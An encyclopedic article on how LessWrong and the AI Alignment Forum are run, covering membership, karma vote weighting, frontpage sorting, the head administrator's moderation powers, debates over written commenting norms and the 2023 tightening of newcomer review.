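# Commenting norms, moderation and harsh critique on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

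## How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are run

LessWrong, founded in 2009, is a public web forum for essays and discussion about how to reason well. It is also one of the main places where people argue about AI alignment, the problem of making very powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. The AI Alignment Forum, opened in 2018, is a smaller sister site for alignment researchers. The same team runs both sites on a shared codebase and database. The team hoped that immediate publication and readers' votes could do for this young field some of what journals and conferences do for older ones, so the comments under a post partly serve as peer review.

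Users and moderators have disagreed for years about how blunt comments may be. Oliver Habryka, the head administrator, often asks people what they think of LessWrong's culture. In his 2025 post *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he writes that more than half the time he hears one of two answers. Some people value the site because it forces writers to get their arguments in order. Others find posting there miserable, because an author puts great effort into a post and commenters attack some side point while implying that the author is a fool. Habryka thinks both are right. He is relying on his memory of conversations rather than a survey, but the two answers summarize the dispute fairly well.

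### Founding, decline and relaunch

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote essays on rationality there almost daily. In 2009 he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and the essays, now known as the Sequences, became its founding texts. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, one of his ulterior motives was to improve people's reasoning so that they would think better about AI, at a time when few took its dangers seriously.

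The site later faded. Scott Alexander, one of its earliest and most prolific contributors, was writing on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By about 2018, the remaining users were voting on whether to close and archive the forum or move to a new platform, LessWrong 2.0, run by Habryka. They chose to move.

LessWrong had nearly died once, so the people running it had reason to worry about anything that might put writers off, and they soon focused on commenters. In about 2017 a moderator named Elizabeth, with Habryka's agreement, told Said Achmiz, a prolific and blunt critic, roughly that he must change his behaviour or face a ban. He declined to change, but was not banned until 2025. Habryka fears that the site could die quietly, with fewer people venturing new ideas and fewer readers visiting as a result, until it is nearly deserted and left with complaints about the surrounding scene.

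### Who may post where

Anyone can open a LessWrong account, vote and comment, though a moderator reviews a newcomer's first post or comment and may reject it. The Alignment Forum is far more selective. Its *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021 and still the site's guide in 2026, put the membership at about 50 to 100 people, most of them researchers at the field's main organisations and their collaborators. Members can post and comment without review and promote other people's writing to the Forum. The team usually offers membership only after several existing members have shown that they are excited by a person's work. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough on its own.

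*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a 2021 post by a researcher whom the moderators had turned away, describes the application process as long and opaque. The researcher had worked with Owen Shen for months on a review of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside machine-learning models) that included summaries of 70 papers. The review appeared on the Forum under both names, but the researcher could not reply to comments there because only members could comment. In a comment on the post, a member of the Forum's team explained why membership was so restricted. Before the launch, the team had talked to researchers, and almost all of them had said they would not take part in an open online forum because the quality of nearly all such forums is so low, so the filter was most of the Forum's appeal to them.

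Both accounts can be true, because a filter strict enough to reassure busy researchers will also exclude some people who should be admitted. The team knew this and accepted it, but applicants would still be better off knowing the standard.

In August 2021 the team made it easier for outsiders to take part. A non-member's writing can now reach the Forum in two ways:

- The non-member posts or comments on LessWrong, where everyone can read it at once. If a Forum member or an administrator thinks it fits, they promote it, and it appears on the Forum as well. The writer keeps ownership of it and can reply there to comments on it.
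- The non-member submits directly on the Forum. The submission goes into a review queue and, whatever the outcome, also appears on LessWrong straight away. The AI Alignment Forum's team undertakes to decide within three days and to give at least a one-sentence explanation for a rejection. The administrators also watch the reaction on LessWrong, and if several Forum members are discussing the piece there, it will probably go through.

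Every post and comment on the Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, marked with the Greek letter omega. A researcher who posts on the Forum sees only selected comments there, but any LessWrong user can comment on the LessWrong copy. The Forum's filter therefore protects its readers from blunt criticism more than it protects the researchers who post there.

According to the guide, something belongs on the Forum if one would bring it up at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab. In a survey, 34 early users rated how often they wanted to see each kind of post on a five-point scale. They gave 4.4 to new theoretical alignment research and 2.2 to clever technical ideas with no bearing on alignment.

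### Karma and votes

Each post and comment has a score, called karma, which readers raise with upvotes and lower with downvotes. A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written. The LessWrong FAQ asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, downvote what they want to see less of, and vote on the post or comment, not the person.

Votes do not all count the same. A user can cast an ordinary vote with a click or a strong vote by holding the button down, and the weight of each depends on the voter's karma. These are some of the steps in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a page that its editors last updated in April 2024:

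| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A single strong downvote from someone with 10,000 karma cancels the ordinary upvotes of nine newcomers. A brand-new user's strong vote counts no more than an ordinary one. Voting power rises slowly at higher karma, so a user with 500,000 karma has less than three times the strong-vote power of a user with 1,000. The system is meant to give people who have earned the community's trust more say than new sign-ups. The drawback is that the users whom earlier voters liked have the most influence over what the site rewards next.

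Comments have a separate agreement vote, which the team introduced as an experiment in 2022. A reader can mark a comment as both worth reading and wrong. Agreement votes don't affect the writer's karma, so in principle an unpopular but well-argued criticism can score high on quality and low on agreement.

The Alignment Forum has its own karma scores. When someone with Forum voting rights votes on a Forum post on LessWrong, the vote changes both the post's LessWrong score and its Forum score.

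Votes are anonymous, and even administrators look at them only when they suspect abuse, such as mass downvoting or fake second accounts. Habryka thinks this anonymity has a side effect in long arguments. Many people vote on a top-level comment and fewer on each reply, until about three levels down nearly all the votes come from moderators and a handful of very active users, whose votes count for more. The author being criticized then mistakes the score for the opinion of the whole site. Habryka calls this a guess because he does not look at the voting data, and nobody outside the team can check it.

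### From draft to main listing

LessWrong accepts posts on almost any subject, and moderators keep the main listing focused by sorting posts into frontpage posts, which appear there by default, and personal blog posts. Personal blog posts appear on the author's page, in the full archive and in the feed of recent comments, but on the home page only for readers who have switched that option on.

The LessWrong FAQ requires a frontpage post to be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. *Renaming "Frontpage"* adds that such posts avoid discussing the site and its community, as well as hot-button topics likely to set off long angry threads. Because frontpage posts avoid discussing the site, arguments over moderation mostly take place off the main listing, where casual readers will not come across them.

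Suppose a doctoral student new to LessWrong publishes an essay on how to test a model for deception and allows the moderators to consider it for the frontpage. Because it is her first post, it is checked before other readers can see it by a moderator, who finds it clear and informed by earlier discussion, approves it, and marks it as a frontpage post. It then appears in the main listing, which ranks posts by karma and age using a formula borrowed from the technology site Hacker News. Five newer users give it ordinary upvotes worth one point each, two users with more than 1,000 karma add two points each, and a veteran with 10,000 karma gives it a strong upvote worth nine. These eight votes add 18 points, which keeps the essay near the top for longer. A member of the Alignment Forum then promotes it there. If the moderators particularly like it, they may curate it, as they do with about three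 posts a week. Curated posts go out by email to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

If she had written about a quarrel among AI safety organisations, the post would have stayed on her personal blog. Authors sometimes object to this. In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator who had moved a post back off the frontpage, causing some confusion and pushback, defended the rule as a way to give readers a space where they can count on not running into internal or political disputes. The moderator compared the frontpage to an academic journal and the alternative to a Facebook wall. *Renaming "Frontpage"* concedes that the name is part of the problem, because personal posts can also appear on the literal front page and being left off it sounds like a verdict on quality. The team's practice has also varied. *1/9/2018 Update Frontpage Views* (2018) records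 that in the first months of the new site the moderators leaned towards promoting personal posts fairly quickly, and warns that this might change.

Shortform, also called quick takes, is a running thread where a user writes brief notes too slight for a post, and others reply.

### Who decides

In practice, the site belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit whose chief executive is Habryka. Its staff and a few others make up the moderation team, and most of its members also write the site's software. Moderators sort new posts, check new users, delete spam and step into threads that are going wrong. They can lock a thread, delete comments, edit a post, limit how often someone may comment, take away a user's votes, or ban the user from the site, usually for a limited time. When they delete a comment, its author automatically gets a private copy. The software also slows down users whose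 writing has attracted many downvotes. Authors with enough karma can remove comments from their own posts and bar particular people from commenting there.

The LessWrong team acknowledges in the site's FAQ that it has no recent document setting out a coherent policy for the whole site. It says it works by case law, deciding each situation on its merits and writing up the reasons. The firm rules concern cheating. Users may not mass-vote, vote through second accounts, or create a new account to get around a ban.

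One person decides the hardest cases, under a tradition Habryka describes as "unilateral dictatorship awarded to a head admin". Before the 2025 ban he considered setting up a kind of court, whose judges he would appoint but who would then have fixed terms and real independence. He decided against it, reasoning that good judges would need to know a lot about moderation and would be expensive. In his experience, panels also do a half-hearted job because their members seldom have much at stake in the result. He also thinks institutions set up committees largely to make decisions harder to attack, and he would rather an unhappy user could talk to the person responsible, who might change his mind on the spot.

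He offers promises about his own behaviour instead of a court, and nobody else enforces them. He will encourage colleagues to publish their disagreements with him, wait at least a few days before banning anyone with a long commenting history, make past decisions easier to find, and nearly always let the person concerned publish a defence on the site.

A user who objects to a decision can message the team, write a post or shortform note about it, or take a complaint about the team itself to the moderator Vaniver. The only further recourse is to try to have Habryka removed, which he says could be done by persuading Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator or Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive. He admits that the process for firing him is less clear than he would like.

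He is comfortable with so few checks mainly because people can easily leave and find plenty of other places to read and discuss interesting ideas. This is true for most readers, but less so for someone trying to make a name in alignment research, because LessWrong is the recommended route to the Alignment Forum, which its team hopes will be the field's archive and library. Unlike LessWrong, the Forum has an independent board, with representatives from the main alignment organisations, that oversees major decisions.

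A few people turn up again and again in these disputes:

- Oliver Habryka is head administrator of LessWrong and chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure.
- Raymond Arnold, a moderator, wrote the long 2023 judgement that put a three-month limit on Achmiz's commenting.
- Ben Pace, another moderator, gave Achmiz a lengthy public warning in about 2018.
- Vaniver, who moderates under that name, receives complaints about the team.
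- Said Achmiz, the commenter whom Habryka banned for three years, is also a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading the site.
- Duncan Sabien is a writer whose conflict with Achmiz ran across many posts and led to Arnold's judgement.
- Zack M. Davis writes about the norms of argument, and Habryka cites him with respect while disagreeing with part of what he says.
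- Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor, argued in 2025 that authors should not be able to ban people from commenting on their posts.

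## Writing down the norms for comments

A forum can set out its commenting norms in a detailed code or a short guideline, or it can leave moderators to judge each case. LessWrong mostly relies on moderators' judgement. It also has several texts on how to comment, but it is unclear how binding they are.

*Pick two*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, argues that rules should ideally be concise, comprehensive and open to only one reading, but that in practice they usually meet only two of these goals. The post grew out of a reply to a user who complained that moderators had punished people for breaking rules nobody had told them about.

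A forum could have just two rules, one against saying false things and one against being a jerk. They are easy to remember and cover most bad behaviour, but a user banned under the second rule can sincerely believe he was only being accurate, and the rule itself won't settle the dispute. A longer code would answer more of these questions in advance, but someone has to write and update it, and users will argue over its wording. Relying on moderators' judgement instead of written rules takes the least work to set up and adapts to new cases, but newcomers can't know beforehand what will get them into trouble, and outsiders have little to check a decision against.

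Some forums combine these approaches. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists things that moderators may remove or ban people for, such as hate speech, mass-downvoting and revealing an anonymous user's real name. It then gives a separate set of softer tips. LessWrong has never separated enforceable rules from tips as clearly.

### The site's own documents

The oldest text in the dispute is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*. Yudkowsky argues that anyone can walk into an online community and anyone can walk out, so it has to stay fun to survive. Moderators who hold back until a case is beyond all dispute, as a police officer would before opening fire, have waited far too long. He writes that he has seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little. ("Rationalist" is the community's word for people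 who try to improve their own reasoning.)

The essay has little to do with how to phrase a comment. In it, Yudkowsky urges readers to downvote bad contributions. His evidence is his own experience, and someone who had watched a forum die of heavy moderation could have written the opposite essay. Oliver Habryka still cites it to defend his decisions as head moderator, on the grounds that LessWrong has debated its premise at great length.

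After the relaunch, the team published LessWrong's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines*. They ask commenters for accuracy, kindness and relevance, in the spirit of Scott Alexander's rule on his blog that a comment should be at least two of true, kind and necessary. They also ask commenters to be open about what they believe, why, and what would change their minds, and to make concrete predictions and bets. The guidelines covered the frontpage, and authors could do as they liked on their personal blogs.

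LessWrong already had a group of moderators, the Sunshine Regiment, who could give good comments extra karma and followed "no hard rules" in choosing them. But when they removed something, they said they would leave a note explaining why.

In May 2023 the team published LessWrong's guide for new users, which describes the site's habits more than it lays down rules. It describes users applauding each other for admitting mistakes, trying to find out what is true rather than to win, and focusing on what would change their minds. They also put numbers on their beliefs, such as giving an event a chance of 1% or lower instead of calling it "extremely unlikely". The guide also lists penalties, from warnings through rate limits to temporary and full bans, but doesn't specify which kinds of comment lead to which penalty.

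For more detail, the guide links to two lists by individual users, Duncan Sabien and Rob Bensinger, with the caveat that they are "not official LessWrong site guidelines".

### Two lists, one comment

Sabien published *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* in early 2023 as a page that people could link to when a conversation went wrong. It has eleven guidelines, numbered from zero, most with a long explanation and sample rewrites. In one rewrite, "Keto works" becomes a report that the speaker lost eight pounds, with details of what he ate, for how long, and how he checked that he was in ketosis.

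Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, liked the list, but it did not match his own idea of the basics. In February 2023 he wrote *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, which has ten headings and a few corollaries. He also posted a longer, plainer version on the EA Forum.

The two are easiest to compare with an example. Suppose someone comments on the doctoral student's essay, which proposes a way to test AI models for deception: "This will never work. Models learn to pass whatever test you give them, as everyone in the field knows. You obviously haven't read the literature, and I think you just want to be reassured." The table uses the guidelines' numbering.

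| The comment | *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* | *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* |
|---|---|---|
| "This will never work." | Give a rough level of confidence (3). Make the claim falsifiable by describing what failure would look like (4). Don't let "work" slide from catching some deception to catching all of it (9). | Define "work" in simple, concrete words (7, reducibility). Put some number on the doubt (7.1, probabilism). |
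| "Models learn to pass whatever test you give them" | Separate what one has observed, such as which models and which tests, from what one infers (2). | The commenter may attack this one point and leave the rest of the essay alone (4, localizability). Flag a way to check it (6, reality-minding). |
| "as everyone in the field knows" | Taken literally, this is false (1). | Readers come away with a less accurate picture of the field (3, non-deception). The phrase would work just as well for a wrong claim (1, truth-seeking). |
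| "You obviously haven't read the literature" | Keep a second explanation in play, such as that she read it and disagreed (6). Separate what she wrote from what it seems to imply (7). | Separate her words, their probable meaning and any conclusion about her as a person (5, alternative-minding). |
| "I think you just want to be reassured." | Behave as if she is also trying to reach the truth (5). Hold oneself to the highest standard when describing someone else's motives (10). | Err towards civility (9, goodwill). Her motives have no bearing on whether the test works (8, purpose-minding). "I think" earns a little credit for flagging an inference (10, experience-owning). |

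Some of the norms don't correspond to any one phrase in the comment. Under Sabien's guideline 8, if the student explains that she meant something narrower, the commenter should let her restate her claim. His guideline 0 says that good discourse takes energy. Bensinger's second heading rules out threats, coercion and publishing people's private details, none of which the commenter attempted. His three remaining corollaries are to make it easy for others to tell how literally to take you (3.1), to focus on the points that would settle the disagreement or say openly that you are changing the subject (8.1), and to present your wishes as your own instead of telling people what they ought to do (10.1).

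A version that satisfies both lists might read: "I think there's about a one in ten chance that this test still catches deception after a model has trained against it. In the two experiments I know of, which you don't discuss, the models learned to pass. Is your test different? A good result on a model that had never seen the test would change my mind." This criticism is more damaging than the original because the student now has two experiments to answer. Both lists allow a commenter to tell an author that her idea will probably fail.

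But the second version takes much longer to write, because the commenter has to look up the experiments and decide what evidence would change his mind. Sabien openly accepts this, and would rather lose some comments than let the general standard decline. When people object that they would never comment if it took so much effort, he thinks the right reply is often "correct, thank you". Losing those comments is a serious drawback for anyone who values quick, blunt objections as a filter on weak ideas.

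The lists also place different obligations on people in a discussion. Under Sabien's definition, breaking a guideline may be exactly right in a particular case, but the person who breaks it carries the burden of proof and should be willing to explain why. If someone politely asks whether they really meant "everyone", they should treat the question as friendly. Bensinger was wary of giving orders, so he used nouns as headings so that people would say a comment was low on "experience-owning" instead of giving a command. He wanted readers to treat the list as ideas to consider. His list also says that anyone may dispute a single point without promising to engage further, a protection for critics that Sabien's list does not spell out.

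In a later annual review of the site's posts, one user declined to upvote Bensinger's list. He thought the advice to seek truth was too obvious to help anyone, and that two people arguing opposite sides can be a healthy way of finding the truth. He also objected to the implication that people should answer arguments only with counter-arguments. He thought the right response to someone who persistently makes bad arguments is sometimes to fire them or take away their political power.

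### Who gets to call them the basics

Sabien tinkered with drafts for over a year, trying to derive good norms from first principles. He gave that up, listed about a dozen people he considered unusually good communicators, including Habryka and Bensinger, and wrote down what set their writing apart. He estimated that they do these things 10 to 1,000 times as often as the general population and two to ten times as often as the median LessWrong user, so he presented the guidelines as a description of good discussion that already exists. However, he chose both the people and the traits himself, and the multiples are his impressions. He reports no count of anyone's writing.

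One commenter was uncomfortable with the framing, comparing it to someone walking into a garden where the commenter spent time and putting up a sign with rules they had no power to enforce. Regulars would know they could ignore the sign, but newcomers would assume they had to obey it. The commenter would have preferred something like "I personally think these norms would be neat". Another user wished Sabien had put his own name in the title.

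Sabien replied that he had considered a more modest title and decided against it. He believed the guidelines were much closer to an objectively correct account than to one user's opinion, so a modest title would have misrepresented his claim. He granted that the discomfort was a real drawback. But a beginner who asked how LessWrong differed from Facebook or Reddit had almost nothing to read, and he expected any attempt to write the list collectively to fail because everyone would act as if they had a veto.

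The commenter was unpersuaded, and said that without evidence, newcomers should not assume Sabien was more likely to be right than they were. Sabien answered that he was only a messenger, that anyone could see from the guidelines that they were useful, and that almost nobody had disputed his choice of model communicators in more than 150 comments. The last point is a weak defence, because people who doubt the rules are unlikely to spend their time attacking the people on the list. The commenter later mentioned bad experiences with one of them. A new user in the thread said the guidelines had been a great help, though the jargon had made him look things up several times.

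One of the site's moderators, who had curated the post, said he liked it a lot and expected to use it as a reference, but he wrote of its ideas, "I'm not endorsing them as 'the norms of LessWrong'". He did say that anyone doing this kind of discussion should be familiar with each idea and use it at least some of the time. He ranked that expectation one step below a guideline, and a guideline one step below a rule.

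The moderator thought most of the list followed from ideas the community already shared, but guideline 10, on describing other people's motives, looked to him like a new rule. He also didn't expect anyone else to endorse the phrase "absolute highest standard", though at least one user soon did. He worried that people might agree the norms were good without agreeing with how Sabien would enforce them. Sabien called them guidelines but had also used the word "norms", and the moderator thought norms could easily become rules.

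The moderator also took seriously Zack M. Davis's reply post, which argued that the real "basics" are principles about how evidence works, rather than a list of guidelines. In Davis's view, different styles of argument can all apply these principles, just as an electric motor and a jet engine both obey the same physics. The moderator came to think that Sabien had described the basics of one type of rationalist discussion. By then Sabien had blocked Davis from commenting on his posts, so Davis could not make the case in the thread.

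### Whether to make a list official

By April 2023 several people had asked LessWrong to adopt one of the lists. Ruby Bloom, who was then leading much of the moderation work, considered the idea in *Should LW have an official list of norms?* He thought a list would help newcomers, give moderators and users a shared standard to point to, and remind everyone else to do better, but he was still inclined against anything called Site Norms.

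He feared that users would aim at the list and lose sight of the truth. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. People would argue like lawyers over whether somebody had broken a norm, and moderators and bystanders would have to rule on it. People with new and interesting ideas also tend to break some rules and say some dumb things along the way. Bloom quoted an old essay of Yudkowsky's about a student whose teacher says the sky is green, and who looks up and sees blue. A student too loyal to the teaching loses the chance to notice the mistake.

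Bloom also argued that users voting on a comment each apply a sense of quality that is subtler than any list. An official list would replace this with the judgement of the LessWrong team, which would write and interpret the list. He did not think the team's judgement was better than the users' collective judgement. He added that moderators at the time mostly acted against people whom users had already downvoted, or surely would have.

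Davis agreed that the answer was no. He thought the previous three months had shown that talk of "norms" was toxic, and that people who disliked a comment should downvote it and move on. Another participant shared some of this bias but thought moderators should still set concrete rules where they could. Sometimes the only workable rule would refer to people's intentions, just as the shortest description of a chess champion's play is that he is trying to win. Others suggested softer names, such as "training wheels", or a collection of posts and comments that showed the site at its best.

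About two weeks later, in *Thoughts on LessWrong norms, the Art of Discourse, and moderator mandate*, Bloom explained the theory behind the moderators' decisions. He believes there is an art of discourse, made up of the ways of communicating that more reliably lead people to true beliefs, and that which ways these are is a fact about the world. The community can discover parts of the art and get other parts wrong. Moderators apply their own understanding of it. A written list can capture some of that understanding, but it doesn't bind them as a constitution would, and they may act against behaviour that no written text mentions.

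Besides their own view of what is good for the site, the moderators weigh the views of certain people they respect, even when they think those people are wrong, and of core contributors with a stake in the site. Bloom named Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander as people whose disapproval he would really care about. The moderators choose which individuals to heed as a check on their own judgement, whereas in April Bloom had relied on the judgement of the whole voting public. This was a noticeable shift, although he presented the post as a description of existing practice.

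### Davis on redress

Bloom first called this system "rule of man", as opposed to the rule of law. He conceded that moderators could be biased or make bad calls, and favoured openness about decisions, where the drawbacks were not too great, so that people could point out mistakes. A commenter replied that this missed much of the value of law. Laws are also vague and flawed, but they give people a standard outside the judge to appeal to. Without one, users cannot show that a decision was wrong.

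Bloom accepted that he had chosen the wrong phrase and edited the post to describe a hybrid system. He said there was an outside standard, the art of discourse itself, and that users could tell the moderators they had misunderstood it.

Davis did not think this gave users any redress. Law lets people with different ideas of a good life get along because it states what they may not do and leaves them otherwise free. A promise that the people in charge are sincerely pursuing something good is not a rule, and he pointed out that the judges of the Inquisition could have made the same promise. He also doubted that the standard existed in any useful form. Probability theory, he wrote, "isn't going to tell you how polite to be". If neither side can consult the standard, a user who says a moderator has misread it is only offering another opinion, and the moderator's opinion decides the matter.

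A moderator accepted the line about politeness but thought Davis had drawn too much from it. He argued that probability theory favours some ways of talking, such as reporting how far evidence moved you, and that psychology bears on which kinds of politeness help a group find the truth. He also thought there was a fact about which human cultures discover important things fastest, even if nobody knows it precisely. But he admitted that his beliefs about moderation did not currently depend much on any of those fields. Davis answered that in this sense the "ideal" amounted to moderators doing what they thought best. He cited the team's plans to restrict Said Achmiz, which seemed to him to rest on some users' dislike of Achmiz's style rather than on any principle the team could write down and enforce neutrally.

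Another commenter who sided with the team conceded more, arguing that LessWrong should try to get some of the benefits of the rule of law, including limits on moderators' power, but that a forum should aim for a much lower standard of justice than a country. They thought a company was a better comparison, because a US company may dismiss someone who has done nothing provably wrong, though they were not very confident of this. Their reply is probably the most honest answer to Davis, because they accept that redress will be weak and claim only that weak redress is tolerable on a website.

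Davis returned to the subject in *Just Make a New Rule!*, a defence of written rules in general. He argues that most people are nothing like the brilliant enemy who finds a way around every rule, whom people imagine when they want leaders to have broad discretion. When the United States banned lead paint in 1978, manufacturers stopped using lead because they only wanted to make paint. Some kept using mercury until a further ban in 1991, then stopped that too. If a rule has a gap, a legislature or a moderator can add a new rule.

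A comment on *Pick two*, posted by its author, describes how this might go on a forum. If the moderator bans the word "moron", somebody writes "idiot", and if that is banned too, somebody writes "numbskull". Eventually the moderator bans "child" as an insult, and a user who posts a family photograph has technically broken the rule. A general ban on insults avoids this problem, but somebody must then decide what counts as an insult. The commenter thinks the US government might be able to finish drafting rules for every case, but the volunteers who run a typical forum could not.

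Davis accepts, as an exception to his own argument, that rules work poorly when people badly want what the rule takes away, and gives income tax as the example. A critic who believes that blunt, repeated questions catch bad ideas is closer to the reluctant taxpayer than to the paint manufacturer, and will in good conscience keep asking them in whatever form the rules still allow. But written limits would at least show him where the line is, and would let the moderators tell an author that her complaint about him was unfounded. Moderators who rely on judgement alone have no agreed basis for telling her that.

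### What applies in 2026

The only firm written rules are still those against cheating, and the team judges everything else case by case. Habryka drew some further guidelines for commenters from Achmiz's 2025 ban.

Several older texts have lapsed. A user once tried to codify the site's existing norms by asking others to propose them one at a time, but the surviving page is titled *Norms survey (dead)*. An introduction to the site's subculture that users wrote for its old wiki (LessWrong, 2015) now has a notice directing readers to a newer welcome page. The Sunshine Regiment's guidelines describe an earlier stage of the site. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* and *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* are still recommended reading but have no official force. Users can cite them in an argument, but breaking one of their guidelines is not in itself an offence.

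The guide for new users is therefore the closest thing to a current statement of what the moderators expect, but parts of it are out of date. It still describes automatic rate limits as an experiment that will start soon, although the team introduced them in June 2023.

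## Admitting newcomers and judging their first posts

Most newcomers first encounter LessWrong's standards when moderators review their first post. Some people who have posted before still need approval each time because the moderators have not cleared them to publish freely.

### What happens to a first submission

Suppose the doctoral student's essay on testing models for deception had begun with four pages on the history of the field and only then described her test. A moderator opens it, usually with just a few minutes to give it, and approves or rejects it. To reject it, the moderator ticks one or more boxes on a list of standard reasons. Each box sends her a longer explanation, and the moderator often adds a personal note. In spring 2023, when this system was new, LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* gave these reasons, among others:

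- The post covers beginners' material about AI, or falls short of the high bar the team sets for posts on that subject.
- It ignores earlier discussion that most readers know, or attacks a position without making clear who holds it.
- It lacks some of the site's basic habits, such as making predictions, defining terms and putting numbers on uncertainty.
- Its opening doesn't make the main point clear.
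- Its reasoning is muddled, for example because the conclusions don't follow or the writer misunderstands how language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) work.
- The writer has copied it from a personal blog without adapting it to LessWrong's readers.
- It is gratuitously offensive. The whole explanation for this one is "Yo, c'mon."

The student's essay would fail because of its opening. The moderators would ask her to state her point in the first couple of paragraphs and hint at her best argument for it, which she could do in an afternoon. A verdict of muddled reasoning is harder to act on or dispute. A sound argument from an unfamiliar field can also look muddled to someone who has only a few minutes to read it.

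A rejected newcomer can try again. Moderators advise her to send something short that makes her strongest argument, though they admit that academics are used to doing the opposite. If she thinks the decision was wrong, she can complain through the usual channels or raise it in the monthly open thread, a page for general questions and discussion. Complaining in public is harder for her than for other users, because anything she submits before the team has approved her may also have to pass review. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, LessWrong's April 2023 announcement of stricter rules, includes a draft FAQ for rejected writers, which warns that moderators read most messages but may not answer and can't get into a long exchange.

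Her rejected essay also goes into a public log, usually with the reason. Ruby Bloom, who announced the log, disliked both of the team's earlier options. Leaving weak posts to the voters wasted many readers' time, and the posts still turned up in search results. If moderators blocked the posts instead, nobody outside the team could see what they had blocked or catch their mistakes. The log let them block a post while still allowing anyone to check the decision. It leaves out ordinary spam, but when a user complained that one offensive comment didn't belong even there, a moderator replied that the team was too busy to sort rejected material any further.

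Bloom argued that newcomers should now be less afraid to submit, since they risked only some feedback from the team instead of downvotes from many strangers. He admitted elsewhere that a public log also embarrasses people and that he had no good solution. At least one newcomer agreed with him about the downvotes. This user found the low scores and critical comments on their first posts jarring and would much rather have had a clear rejection.

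### The change of April 2023

The team tightened its standards because more and more newcomers came to talk about AI and had little attachment to the site's way of arguing. This had been going on for a few years but became much more extreme within months in early 2023. In April, the team told users to expect heavier moderation, especially of newer accounts. They said that within a day or so, new users would need probably between 1 and 10 karma before they could vote, and their comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them. Until the rejection log was ready, moderators planned to strong-downvote posts that fell short.

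Bloom estimated how far the bar had moved on a rough scale that he said he hadn't thought about very hard. Spam is at level 0 and the very top researchers' work is at level 7. Level 2 is earnest and mostly readable, level 3 is not badly confused, level 4 goes beyond beginners' questions, and level 5 is new and interesting. Until then, moderators had let through anything at level 2 or above, sometimes downvoting a post they had approved. Bloom now expected to require something between 2.5 and 4.

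He thought moderators could get better at telling good posts from bad, but that at any given level of skill they could let in fewer bad posts only by turning away more good ones. He argued that the right balance depends on how many people are arriving. A few confused newcomers do little harm, because regular users can answer them and show them how the site works. If ten times as many came, he would accept more wrongful rejections to protect the discussion. The team was already debating whether the number of new users would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year.

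The moderator who wrote the announcement compared LessWrong to a university, where undergraduates learn, graduate students and professors do original research, and both depend on the university not admitting everyone who applies. A first post was therefore something like an admissions essay. It should state its intended audience and main point within about three sentences, and preferably mention the best evidence for that point. Writers could be more adventurous once they had shown they could be clear.

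Comparing the process to university admissions makes it sound more thorough than it is. A university looks at years of grades and references, while a LessWrong moderator has one piece of writing and little time. The moderator who made that comparison also compared the team to magazine editors facing a pile of submissions, which is more accurate. An editor's rejection means that the piece didn't work for that magazine, and is weak evidence about the writer's ability.

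### What newcomers keep sending

Posts about AI faced the most scrutiny, mainly because there were so many. The moderator had begun a list of common mistakes. One was proposing to build an AI that does nothing. He called this a very expensive rock, because other people would still build AIs that act. Another was proposing to tell an AI to do something that sounds good in English, without explaining how to make it do even roughly that. He added that researchers disagreed about how settled the second objection was.

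Another group argued that alignment was doomed. The moderator didn't strongly disagree, but found most of these posts badly argued. After Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on AI in *TIME*, others arrived to call the community a doomsday cult. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first reaction to an extreme claim, but said that repeating it added nothing because so many people had already made the point.

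He estimated that a rejected writer who still wanted to contribute on AI would need to spend about 16 hours on background reading and another four working on one question they couldn't yet answer. He was happy to lose people who seemed confused and were unwilling to put in that time.

He was also wary of posts about quantum immortality (the idea that, if every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, a person will always find themselves in a branch where they survive) and Roko's basilisk (a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who didn't help to create it). He thought these topics attracted anxious people who were trying to reason their way out of a fear and only found more to worry about, though in theory someone could say something new about them. He suggested that such people go outside and see their friends. He also turned away first posts asking for help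 with depression or a mystery illness, and felt bad about it. The site had some useful advice, but had never had the resources to help everyone. One user was sorry to see this, having learned a lot from self-help posts on the site.

Criticism of LessWrong's own views was hard to judge. The moderator wrote that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism", because a forum that does it can easily slide into groupthink. But he also found that much of the criticism was poorly thought out or repeated arguments the site had already discussed at length. The draft FAQ advised critics to address the reasons people hold a view as well as the view itself. One commenter wanted the team to say explicitly that challenges to basic assumptions were welcome, but thought regulars were tired of hearing that someone could simply unplug a dangerous computer.

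This is reasonable, but it favours people who already know the site. Someone from economics or law may find a real flaw but describe it in terms that no LessWrong post uses. A moderator reading quickly could easily conclude that they had ignored earlier discussion.

Bloom first thought of rejecting nearly all beginners' material on AI, then found that he didn't like closing the door completely. He wanted such people to have some kind of home. The team began redirecting them to open threads for basic AI questions, where established users could answer if they wished. He also considered:

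- a "101 friendly" tag that authors could put on posts where they welcomed beginners, with some new users allowed to comment only there;
- a wiki collecting the arguments for and against particular claims;
- Stampy, an existing question-and-answer site about AI safety, which he thought suited one-sentence questions better than longer ones.

Open threads only help if somebody answers. One user warned that when there are too many basic questions, the questions go unanswered or only other enthusiastic beginners answer them.

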